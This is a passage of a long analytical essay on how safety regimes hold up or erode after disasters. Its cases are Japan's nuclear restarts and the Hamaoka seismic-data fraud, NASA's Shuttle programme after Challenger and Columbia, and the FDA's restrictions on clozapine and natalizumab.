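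The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old regulator in September 2012. It can refuse any restart, and parliament must approve its five commissioners. Its standards took effect in July 2013. Owners had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power, and be able to control a meltdown. They also had to build a separate emergency control centre for use after a terrorist attack. They were later given five years from the approval of each plant's detailed design to build it. The standards apply to old reactors as well as new ones, whereas the previous regulator had no legal power to make owners upgrade existing plants.

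Unlike the American rules after Three Mile Island, the standards leave out evacuation plans, which is a large gap. Local governments write the plans, and the NRA does not assess them when it decides on a restart.

Sendai 1, in the south-west, was the first reactor to restart, in August 2015. The NRA later enforced its deadlines for building emergency control centres. In 2019 it refused several utilities' requests for more time, and Kyushu Electric had to stop Sendai 1 in March 2020 until it had finished the work. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, because the owner of a reactor at Tsuruga could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The owner had also rewritten geological data in the documents it submitted.

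### The 40-year limit

Japan later loosened one safeguard, the limit on how long reactors can operate. In 2012 parliament set the limit at 40 years, with a single extension of up to 20. In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices, it excluded time offline for safety reviews or court orders from the limit. A reactor that was idle for ten years for these reasons can therefore run until 70 years after it first started. The industry ministry now decides on extensions, while the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) checks each reactor's condition after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

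The NRA's commissioners approved their part of this change four to one in February 2023. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist who oversaw the earthquake reviews, voted against it. He objected that no new scientific finding had prompted the change, and that the longer the NRA spent reviewing a reactor, the older that reactor could now get before it had to close.

If he was right about the science, the change was not strictly a relaxation. But the old limit was not very scientific either. US licences also run for 40 years, a figure the NRC's history calls a "rather arbitrary compromise" based on how long utilities took to pay off fossil-fuel plants. In 1991 the NRC approved technical rules for renewing licences by up to 20 years. An idle reactor also ages more slowly in one important way, because neutrons are no longer making its steel vessel more brittle, although its concrete and cables continue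 to deteriorate. Anyone could check whether a reactor had passed Japan's old, crude limit, but the new limit depends on the NRA's judgement, which relies on what the owners tell it.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. The NRA approved two of the plant's reactors under the new standards in 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the plant, because a worker had entered the control room using a colleague's identity card and the company had left intruder detectors broken. The NRA put the detector failures, but not the identity-card incident, in the most serious of its four categories, and kept the ban until the end of 2023. Local politicians then took almost two more years to give their approval, and TEPCO restarted reactor 6 in January 2026.

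By then, TEPCO had fitted filtered vents, which release pressure while trapping most of the radioactive material, and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions like those at Fukushima. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) links the restart to the need for electricity during a global oil crisis. It also describes the problem of storing spent fuel, which the restart did not solve. The pool at reactor 6 is 88 percent full, and Japan has no permanent place to put the waste.

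### The Hamaoka data

Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, and a higher estimate would mean more reinforcement. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees manipulated the estimate. They told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that they had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. They had actually picked the wave they wanted first, then chosen 19 others that made it look average.

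Suppose 200 simulations give shaking with an average strength of 1,000 units. A random sample of 20 would probably average close to 1,000, so the wave nearest the middle of the sample would be a fair choice. But someone who prefers 800 can pick a wave of that strength first, then add 19 others scattered around it. Each simulation may be correct, and a reviewer who sees only those 20 has little chance of noticing how they were chosen.

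A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper conduct in at least 208, but had too few documents to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior managers dismissed concerns employees raised in 2019 and 2021. In 2023, the NRA had broadly accepted Chubu's figure for the strongest shaking. It learned of the problem from a whistleblower and suspended its review in December 2025 after months of investigation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

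American officials had made a similar mistake with the polio vaccine. At first, they saw records only for the batches that makers wanted to sell. If the NRA had demanded every simulation that Chubu ran, or had run some itself, employees would have had a much harder time hiding the selection.

The lawyers linked the misconduct to pressure from executives, who had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible when the review dragged on. The executives had a commercial reason to hurry, because Japan opened its household electricity market to competition in 2016 and Kansai Electric, which supplies the neighbouring region, had restarted several reactors while Chubu had none running. But delays can't be the whole explanation, since the committee traced the manipulation back to 2012 at the latest, before the new standards took effect and before Chubu had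 submitted any application.

### Energy cost and the regulator

Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing the country's idle reactors cost about 3.6 trillion yen in extra fuel in 2013 alone. By 2026, acceptance of nuclear power had gradually grown as households paid more for fuel, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for faster restarts as energy costs rose.

The NRA has mostly withstood this pressure. It stopped Sendai 1 over a missed deadline, kept TEPCO waiting more than two and a half years over security, and rejected Tsuruga even though the owner had spent years on the application. In September 2026, more than 15 years after the disaster, only 11 reactors were operating and 20 were offline. A regulator that put energy supply first would probably have let more of them run. The strongest counterevidence is the 2023 change to the operating limit, when four of the five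 commissioners treated how long a reactor may run as an energy policy question for others to decide.

At Hamaoka, the pressure affected the company's employees, who produced the evidence the NRA had to rely on. Making a regulator independent of ministers does not solve this problem, and it may give applicants more reason to cheat, because they can no longer count on a friendly ministry to approve a weak application. The NRA needs enough of its own experts to repeat the important calculations, and whistleblowers need somewhere to report problems when their managers ignore them.

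Rees's argument also applies to Japan. Japanese media warned that the scandal could revive doubts about nuclear power in general, which would hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. In 2012, Japan's nuclear companies founded a body similar to INPO. But peer reviewers mainly look at how people operate and maintain a plant, and would be unlikely to redo another company's earthquake simulations.

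The scandal has done Chubu far more damage than an honest application would probably have done in the same year. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reported that the company's president and chairman resigned in September 2026 and that it formally withdrew both applications. In October it announced a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). On 26 November it gave the industry minister a reform plan and announced penalties for seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). In a Xinhua report of 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 张 (2026) cites Japanese media as saying that the NRA's staff had placed the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year. Chubu still intends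 to apply again once it has reorganised.

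## The Space Shuttle after Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews. After Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the rocket joint that had failed and set up a new safety office. The redesigned joint lasted until the programme ended, but the safety office never gained the independence investigators had asked for. In February 2003, Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth because insulating foam had damaged it. Foam had come loose on most flights. NASA both ran the Shuttle and decided whether it was fit to fly, whereas American nuclear plants had an outside regulator that could close them.

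### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the Shuttle's thrust at launch. Workers assembled each one from steel segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, hot gas blew past the seals of a joint in the right booster. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, never tested the joint adequately and came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers argued against flying because of the cold. NASA's managers in effect wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

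The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reported in June 1986. It told NASA to replace or redesign the joint, to test it over the full range of temperatures in conditions as close as possible to a real launch, and to have outside experts oversee the work. The commission also wanted NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed and to create a safety office with "direct authority" across the agency.

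NASA's plan for the new joint, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, made keeping to the schedule a secondary aim and let engineers reuse existing hardware only where this did not compromise safety. They added a metal lip to stop the joint from opening under pressure, a third O-ring, and heaters. Flights resumed on 29 September 1988.

This restart was much sounder than the Comet's in March 1954, because engineers knew the root cause and had tested the repair against it. None of the 110 Shuttle flights after Challenger was lost to a booster joint failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that record alone is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent. But the boosters parachuted into the sea after each launch, so engineers could recover them, take the joints apart and look for damage.

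The recovery from Challenger cost about $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew. NASA also lost customers when President Reagan ended the Shuttle's business of launching private satellites and the Air Force turned to single-use rockets. These losses should have reduced the pressure on NASA to fly often.

### A safety office without authority

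NASA created the new safety office at its Washington headquarters in July 1986, but did not give it direct authority. The centres that ran human space flight, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, kept their own safety staff, who reported to the centres' directors. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that these staff got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. It concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation.

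NASA did not change how it funded safety work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 programmes were buying safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much scrutiny it received. One official at NASA's Texas centre held four safety roles across the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, this official had to give headquarters an independent assessment of work that included their own.

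In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed that every launch require three "keys", one held by an independent safety body. The board had doubts about the details but agreed that someone outside the programme needed the power to stop a launch. The panel that reviewed American nuclear tests after Baneberry had held such a power in practice, though not formally. The Shuttle's safety staff usually had less information and analytical capacity than the managers they had to persuade.

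### A decade of savings

In early 1991, less than three years after the return to flight, NASA set a goal of cutting the Shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year. Some people thought NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that layers of inspections had bloated the safety programme. Over the next decade, the Shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. The workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002.

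NASA did this without being forced to by a rival. With the Cold War over, the government had less reason to spend heavily on human space flight, and NASA chose to keep all its major programmes on a flat budget. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any cost overruns on the planned International Space Station had to come out of the money for human space flight. The Shuttle was the only other large programme in that category, so NASA repeatedly used Shuttle money to cover the station's overruns.

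In 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, justified the cuts on technical grounds. It called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to freeze the design, supervise its contractors less closely and shrink the safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety advisers replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was dismantling a system in which government and contractor teams checked each other's work.

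In 1996 NASA handed much of the Shuttle's operation to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of its main contractors. The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had done. It had to meet safety targets before it could earn performance fees, but it kept 35 percent of any savings it made. NASA cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Also in 1996, NASA moved control of the programme from Washington back to Texas, reversing a reform made after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, called this "a safety issue" and resigned.

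The cuts to inspections are better described as erosion than relaxation because, although officials made them openly and gave reasons, the evidence was poor. Kraft's committee relied heavily on the Shuttle's good record since Challenger, but by early 1995 the Shuttle had flown only about 40 times in that period, and the loss rate could still have been around 7 percent per flight. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment had calculated that if the Shuttle was 98 percent reliable, which was within the range of estimates at the time, NASA had an even chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights.

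The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to how much the savings contributed to the loss of Columbia. An analysis in 1994 had called the first cuts healthy, and the board found no evidence that putting the work under one main contractor had by itself made the Shuttle technically riskier. NASA also changed course before the accident. It stopped reducing its workforce and started hiring in 2000, and moved the programme's management back to Washington in 2002. The board still judged that by Columbia's last flight the programme was running too close to too many limits.

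### How foam became routine

The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal, broken off during launch and hit the orbiter. Foam insulation prevented this, but the foam came off in pieces. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail against them left a mark.

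The board traced how NASA handled debris over two decades. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand over a fitting that connected the tank to the orbiter.

| Launch | Damage | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Over 300 heat-shield tiles needed replacing | Replaced them |
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the left ramp | Repaired the orbiter and closed the case without fixing the cause |
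| December 1988 | 707 marks on the orbiter and one tile missing | Had the crew inspect the damage in orbit, then improved the booster coating thought to have come off |
| June 1992 | Largest area of tile damage up to then | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| November 1997 | 308 marks | Altered the foam over the next nine flights, until losses reached an "acceptable level" |
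| October 2002 | Foam from the left ramp hit a booster | Ordered a study, then flew twice before it was due |

NASA could have lost another crew in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger and within ten weeks of restarting. The shuttle lost a tile that happened to be over a thick aluminium plate. The commander later said that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

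After the October 2002 launch, NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the lost foam as an official anomaly, which would have required resolving the problem or proving it harmless before the next flight. Managers refused, although they had classified every previously known loss from the ramp that way. They cleared the next launch with a list of reasons. Two were false statements that the ramp's design had not changed, and most of the others amounted to the fact that foam had not yet caused a disaster.

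The headquarters safety office supported them by estimating a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. The estimate used data from 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although nobody had ever seen foam come off the right one. The board looked at the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses, or about one in ten. Some of those losses had gone unnoticed for years. NASA could not examine the foam the way it examined the booster joints, because the tanks were destroyed after each launch.

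On 16 January 2003, foam from the left ramp struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the orbiter in space that might have shown whether the wing was in danger, but managers refused. Columbia's engineers then had to prove the danger without pictures, much as Thiokol's engineers had been asked to prove that Challenger was unsafe. Columbia's engineers estimated the damage with a computer model meant for debris about 400 times smaller. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasons for continuing to fly after October and called them "lousy" in an email. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

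### A deadline for the space station

By 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House would consider expanding it only if NASA showed it could control costs and keep to a schedule. To do so, NASA had to finish a basic version of the station, which needed a connecting module called Node 2. Planners set the module's launch for 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at first, but flights had slipped by late summer 2002. NASA kept the date, even though meeting it would have meant preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months.

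NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the Node 2 launch deadline. Senior officials told the Columbia accident board there was no undue pressure, but staff in the shuttle and station programmes said there was, and the board believed them. It also thought the deadline had probably influenced the decision to keep flying after the foam loss of October 2002, because a long delay would have kept astronauts on the station past their 180-day limit and pushed back Node 2. Columbia's last flight was not going to the station, but NASA needed the orbiter back in time for a station mission that autumn.

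The Rogers Commission had specifically warned against this kind of schedule pressure. NASA had gained some relief when it lost its commercial and military customers, but it had created a new reason to hurry by making the space station depend on the Shuttle.

### The return of 2005

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before flying again, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The others dealt with the longer term. The board did not believe NASA could operate the Shuttle safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". It wanted an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

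NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to follow the recommendations exactly, according to Spaceflight Now. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, monitored the work. In June 2005 it found that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 conditions. Astronomy's *Panel* (2005) reported that the other three required NASA to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the orbiter more resistant to impacts and develop a way to repair it in orbit. The group said that NASA had made real progress on these and that the gaps did not mean the Shuttle was unsafe.

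The panel could not block the launch. SpaceNews reported at the time that O'Keefe's successor, Mike Griffin, made the decision. Engineers still could not say precisely how dangerous ice from the tank was, but senior managers judged the risk acceptable. The board had expected NASA to meet a condition before flying, but the administrator could now weigh it as one factor among several.

Discovery took off on 26 July 2005, and a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound broke off the tank. The foam came from a different ramp, which NASA had chosen to leave in place, and missed the orbiter. NASA suspended further flights the next day, while Discovery was still in space. In August, some members of the panel criticised NASA's preparations in an annex to the panel's final report, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*.

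The third halt ended on 4 July 2006, when NASA resumed flights after removing the second ramp. NASA still could not promise that the tank would shed no foam. Crews inspected the heat shield in orbit on every mission, and NASA had rescue plans in case they found serious damage. These precautions were more robust than the foam repairs of the 1990s because they did not depend on the foam staying on. NASA flew 21 more missions without losing a crew. President Bush had already decided in 2004 to retire the Shuttle once the station was complete, so these safeguards were needed only until 2011.

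### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept such risks. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed procedure, and she rejected the view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. When engineers first saw O-ring damage, they studied it and decided it was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. The next flight went well, so they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged later damage against it. After several rounds, they were accepting damage they would have rejected at the start.

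Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) also describes her idea of "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation. A manager who reads a one-page summary may never learn how uncertain the engineers were.

Columbia fits Vaughan's theory closely. A few days after the accident, the Shuttle's programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in that job could have said the same about O-ring damage before Challenger. The official findings also match her theory, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that compares the two accidents. That chapter concluded that the causes of the institutional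 failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

### Drift toward the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as moving within a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke if its work crosses the first edge, staff have more work than they can handle beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push the work away from the first edge by cutting costs, and employees push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Together, these constant pressures move the work toward the third edge.

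Backup safeguards can make this drift harder to notice. If three people check the same bolt, two of them can skip the check for years without any visible effect. Each may reasonably assume the others are still checking and save a little time without feeling reckless, until all three miss a loose bolt.

Vaughan's theory is about how people interpret warnings, while Rasmussen's is about the pressures that act on people even when there are no warnings. Both seem necessary to explain the Shuttle's history. Budget cuts explain why NASA had fewer inspectors, but not why well-informed managers looked at photographs of missing foam and treated it as a repair job. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that produces the kind of drift he predicted. This suggests that his reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how often real organisations behave that way.

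### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows that foam destroyed Columbia can search the records and find the decisions that led to it. Before the accident, NASA's managers had to pick foam out from thousands of other hazards. Their list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the orbiter and crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. If another hazard had caused an accident, investigators could probably have written an equally convincing history of how NASA came to accept it. Rasmussen's model has a similar weakness. Nobody can see the boundary in advance, so an organisation without accidents may be far from it or just lucky.

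The board did not entirely avoid this problem. It asked how NASA could have missed the signals, and acknowledged that it could see the agency's "blind spots" only in hindsight. NASA's engineers had also repeatedly tried to stop the foam loss, including by drilling vent holes to release trapped gas, which suggests that they still cared about the hazard.

But a team of reviewers described the erosion almost three years before the Columbia accident, so hindsight cannot explain their account. After several close calls in 1999, they told NASA that the desire to cut costs was eroding its management of risk. They also warned against accepting a risk "solely because of prior success", which is close to a diagnosis of normalised deviance.

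The warnings about debris were less clear. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that damaged or missing tiles would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of this risk. NASA praised their work but made limited use of it. A manager who fully trusted their figure might still have put other dangers first, because many estimates of the Shuttle's overall risk were at least ten times higher. Their analysis also concerned tiles, whereas the foam that fatally damaged Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

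### Measuring what organisations forget

Following many organisations over time, including some that had no serious failure, is a fairer test than looking back from one disaster. *Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) did this with organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, examining separately how each organisation's earlier successes and failures were related to its later performance. Organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned from it.

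These results may help explain why the booster joint fared so much better than the foam. A leaking joint had killed a crew, but every mission with a foam strike before 2003 had counted as a success. The study is observational, so its results could have other explanations. For example, new rockets tend to fail most in their early flights, and their engineers would be improving them anyway.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines why organisations often return to their old ways after a serious error. The researchers studied 146 drug companies, 33 percent of which had a serious error with a drug between 1997 and 2004. Polidoro wrote in Avnet's *Never Again…* that these companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing. The researchers argue that an error makes a company focus on safety over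 goals such as innovation and efficiency; as the error recedes, those goals regain their importance and the company begins to forget. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) applies this cycle to both NASA and BP.

NASA's 1991 savings plan fits this account well because it was partly a response to the belief that the agency had overcorrected after Challenger. Boeing's production lapses between the two groundings of the 737 MAX raise a similar question. But patents and drug tests measure where a company puts its effort, not whether patients were safer. A drug company might also apply for fewer patents because the error had left it short of money.

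Some organisations seem to retain the lessons of accidents for longer. The US Navy lost the submarine Thresher in 1963 and set up a programme called SUBSAFE within two months. SUBSAFE limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had been independently recertified. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme was still working 40 years later. The people who enforced its rules did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and they rarely granted exceptions. The Navy also trained its staff on past disasters, including those of other organisations. Its nuclear propulsion programme had taught more than 5,000 people about Challenger since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training on its own accidents. Not long before the board reported, senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session of the Navy's Challenger seminar.

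## Medicines and implants brought back under restrictions

Regulators sometimes let a dangerous medicine back into use because some patients have nothing better. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that had killed patients in Finland, and brought back natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that can lead to a fatal brain infection. It also allowed alosetron, a bowel drug, and silicone breast implants to return. In July 2025 it halted Elevidys, a gene therapy, and partly restarted it within ten days. Clinics mostly followed the clozapine rules, which they had to meet before a patient could get the drug. Breast implant makers promised to follow women for ten years after surgery but soon lost touch with many.

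### Conditions attached to a sale

NASA could inspect every Shuttle before launch, but doctors prescribe medicines in thousands of clinics that no inspector visits. American law also lets them ignore much of the advice on a drug's label. The FDA has more power over distribution than over prescribing, because it can bar a manufacturer from supplying anyone who hasn't met certain conditions.

Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 500, and a blood test shows the damage two weeks before the patient feels ill. The FDA could print a warning and hope that doctors order the test. It could also restrict distribution by requiring doctors to take a course and become certified before prescribing the drug, entering every patient in a registry, and barring pharmacies from dispensing the next month's tablets until they have seen a test result. Or it could allow sales and require the maker to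 run a post-approval study that follows several thousand patients and reports what happens to them, which may protect later patients but does little for the first ones.

A 2007 law gave the FDA the power to impose a package of such restrictions, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Before that, the agency mostly relied on agreements with companies that wanted approval.

### Clozapine and the Finnish deaths

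Clozapine went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. It was the first drug to relieve psychosis without the stiffness and tremors that earlier drugs caused. In 1975 Finnish authorities linked it to agranulocytosis, in which patients lose almost all their neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and can die of an ordinary infection.

Accounts of the death toll differ. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* counts ten cases among about 3,000 Finnish patients, seven of them fatal. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* reports nine deaths. Britain withdrew clozapine. Its Swiss maker, Sandoz, stopped developing it but kept producing it for sale in Europe, where doctors began weekly blood tests.

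In 1988 the American psychiatrist John Kane and colleagues published a trial that revived interest in clozapine. They compared clozapine with an older drug in 268 patients whom other medicines had not helped. About 30 percent improved on clozapine, compared with 4 percent on the older drug. Britain licensed clozapine again in early 1989, and the FDA approved it later that year for severely ill patients who had not responded to other treatment.

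Both countries made blood tests compulsory, a policy known as "no blood, no drug". American patients had a test every week and got only a week's tablets at a time. If the white cell count fell too low, the doctor stopped the drug, and a patient who had developed agranulocytosis could not take it again. The tests could give warning early enough for the bone marrow to recover. Unlike NASA's new booster joint, they could not remove the root cause, because nobody knew why clozapine destroyed neutrophils in some people.

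### The price of the test

Sandoz at first sold clozapine in the United States only as part of a package called the Clozaril Patient Management System. Buyers had to use Caremark, a subsidiary of the medical supplier Baxter, for the weekly test. The package cost $172 a week, or about $9,000 a year. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, states that sued Sandoz quoted a company document as putting the cost of the drug at $500 a year.

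Sandoz could argue that a single system would stop patients from skipping tests, but the FDA did not think safety required this particular system. Citeline's *SANDOZ' CPMS PATIENT MANAGEMENT SYSTEM MUST BE DELETED FROM CLOZARIL LABEL* reported that in July 1990 Paul Leber, an FDA director, told the company to take the system's name off the drug's label and describe what any acceptable system should include.

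States began suing that December. They alleged illegal tying, which means forcing customers who want one product to buy another, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Sandoz opened up distribution in May 1991, and an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission later barred it from making buyers purchase other services. In September 1992 it settled with the states for $20 million. Buyers were to get back $38 of every $172 they had paid, according to Citeline's *SANDOZ AND CAREMARK SETTLE CLOZARIL ANTITRUST CASE WITH $20 MIL. FUND*. The settlement covered about 10,000 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Maker Sets Up Suit Settlement Fund* (1992).

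In the earlier cases, the cost of a safeguard gave people a reason to weaken it, but Sandoz had a reason to keep this one expensive because its competitors could not offer a cheaper test. The dispute also allowed a rough check of the company's argument, since the exclusive package ended while the compulsory test continued.

### Expected deaths and actual deaths

Honigfeld (1996), in *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths*, examined the American registry from February 1990 to December 1994. About 97 percent of the organisations treating patients adhered closely to the rules. Most of this period came after Sandoz gave up its exclusive package, which suggests that compulsory testing did not depend on a single supplier.

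The registry recorded 382 cases of agranulocytosis and 12 deaths among 99,502 patients. Honigfeld would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths, based on research from before the drug went on sale. If those expected numbers are right, 137 lives were saved in five years. Sandoz ran the registry and employed Honigfeld, so the assumptions behind the expected numbers deserve scrutiny.

The figure of 995 cases is based on 1 percent of patients developing agranulocytosis, and the figure of 149 deaths on 15 percent of those patients dying. The 1 percent rate may have been too high. The rate in Finland before routine testing was 0.33 percent, slightly lower than the American registry's 0.38 percent. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by a European group of clozapine experts, draws on 108 studies with 448,647 users and reports the same prevalence of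 agranulocytosis before and after monitoring began in 1990. Stopping the drug when the count starts to fall should prevent some cases, but a large effect is hard to see in these figures.

There is better evidence that monitoring prevented deaths. Seven of the ten Finnish patients with agranulocytosis died, compared with 3 percent of the American ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because without routine tests Finnish doctors would mostly have noticed patients who were already ill. Even so, if Honigfeld's 15 percent death rate is right, the 382 cases would have led to about 57 deaths, but only 12 occurred. By this estimate, monitoring saved around 45 lives in the five years, a third of the published figure.

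The registry refused clozapine to 28 patients and cleared 15 of them after reviewing more data. These numbers exclude patients who never asked for the drug because they feared the weekly blood draws, and those whose doctors didn't want the paperwork.

### Loosening the clozapine rules

The FDA loosened the testing schedule in steps. From 1998, patients who had taken clozapine for six months could have a test every two weeks, and from 2005 those who had taken it for a year could have one every four weeks. In 2015 the agency combined the makers' separate registries into one REMS. It also lowered the neutrophil thresholds for action by 500 cells per microlitre, which let more people with naturally low counts take the drug. Britain kept the old thresholds, which *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* describes as arbitrary and as having a wide margin of safety.

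Good evidence supported these changes. In the studies the European group reviewed, 84 percent of agranulocytosis cases began in the first 18 weeks and 89 percent in the first year. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* puts the risk after the first year at 0.39 cases per 1,000 patients per year. At that rate, doctors would do about 33,000 four-weekly tests for each case.

In November 2021 a new computer system for the clozapine REMS caused so much trouble that the FDA let pharmacists dispense the drug without the system's authorisation. The agency stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme on 24 February 2025 and formally ended it on 13 June. Pharmacies no longer need to see a blood count before dispensing clozapine, but the FDA (2025) still recommends the same tests, and the label still carries the FDA's most prominent kind of warning.

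The FDA had used 20 years of data from several health systems to examine the risk and doctors' behaviour. It found that the risk was highest in the first months but never reached zero, and that frequent tests were still necessary. Since 1989, doctors had generally become aware of the risk and gained better training and guidelines. In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers agreed that testing should continue but that doctors no longer needed to report the results. Patients and carers told the advisers that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment.

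Testing long-term patients less often was strictly a relaxation, and it came late. A large American study found in 1993 that most cases came early, yet patients in their tenth year still needed weekly tests until 1998. The delay was harmful because clozapine can work when other drugs have failed, and The Medical Letter (2025) notes that it has reduced suicide risk more than other antipsychotics. A registry of people taking clozapine doesn't include suicides among people who never received it.

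Ending the programme is harder to classify. The FDA concluded that doctors would do the tests without being forced to, not that clozapine was safer than people had feared. ASCP, a society of specialists in psychiatric drugs, welcomed letting doctors decide according to each patient's needs. Leaving the decision to doctors is probably right for someone who has taken clozapine for years. The case is weaker for the first 18 weeks, when one missed test matters most, and the FDA could have kept a compulsory check for that period alone. If new patients' tests lapse, the change will have eroded the safeguard, and this may take longer to notice because doctors no longer report results to a central registry.

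### Natalizumab and a dormant virus

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells enter the brain and damage the insulation around nerve fibres. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, keeps these cells in the blood. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of results from trials meant to last two. The drug cut relapses by about two thirds in the main trial.

On 28 February 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales of their multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (Tysabri) because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). This infection is caused by the JC virus, which lies dormant in more than half of adults and destroys brain tissue when immune cells fail to control it. Investigators soon identified a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour. Two of the three patients died.

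During the halt, researchers reviewed about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, using brain scans and spinal fluid tests where they could. They found no confirmed cases beyond the three already known. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment, although with so few cases it could have been nearly three times as high. Officials therefore had an estimate of the risk before they restarted sales, unlike the committee that cleared the Comet in 1954.

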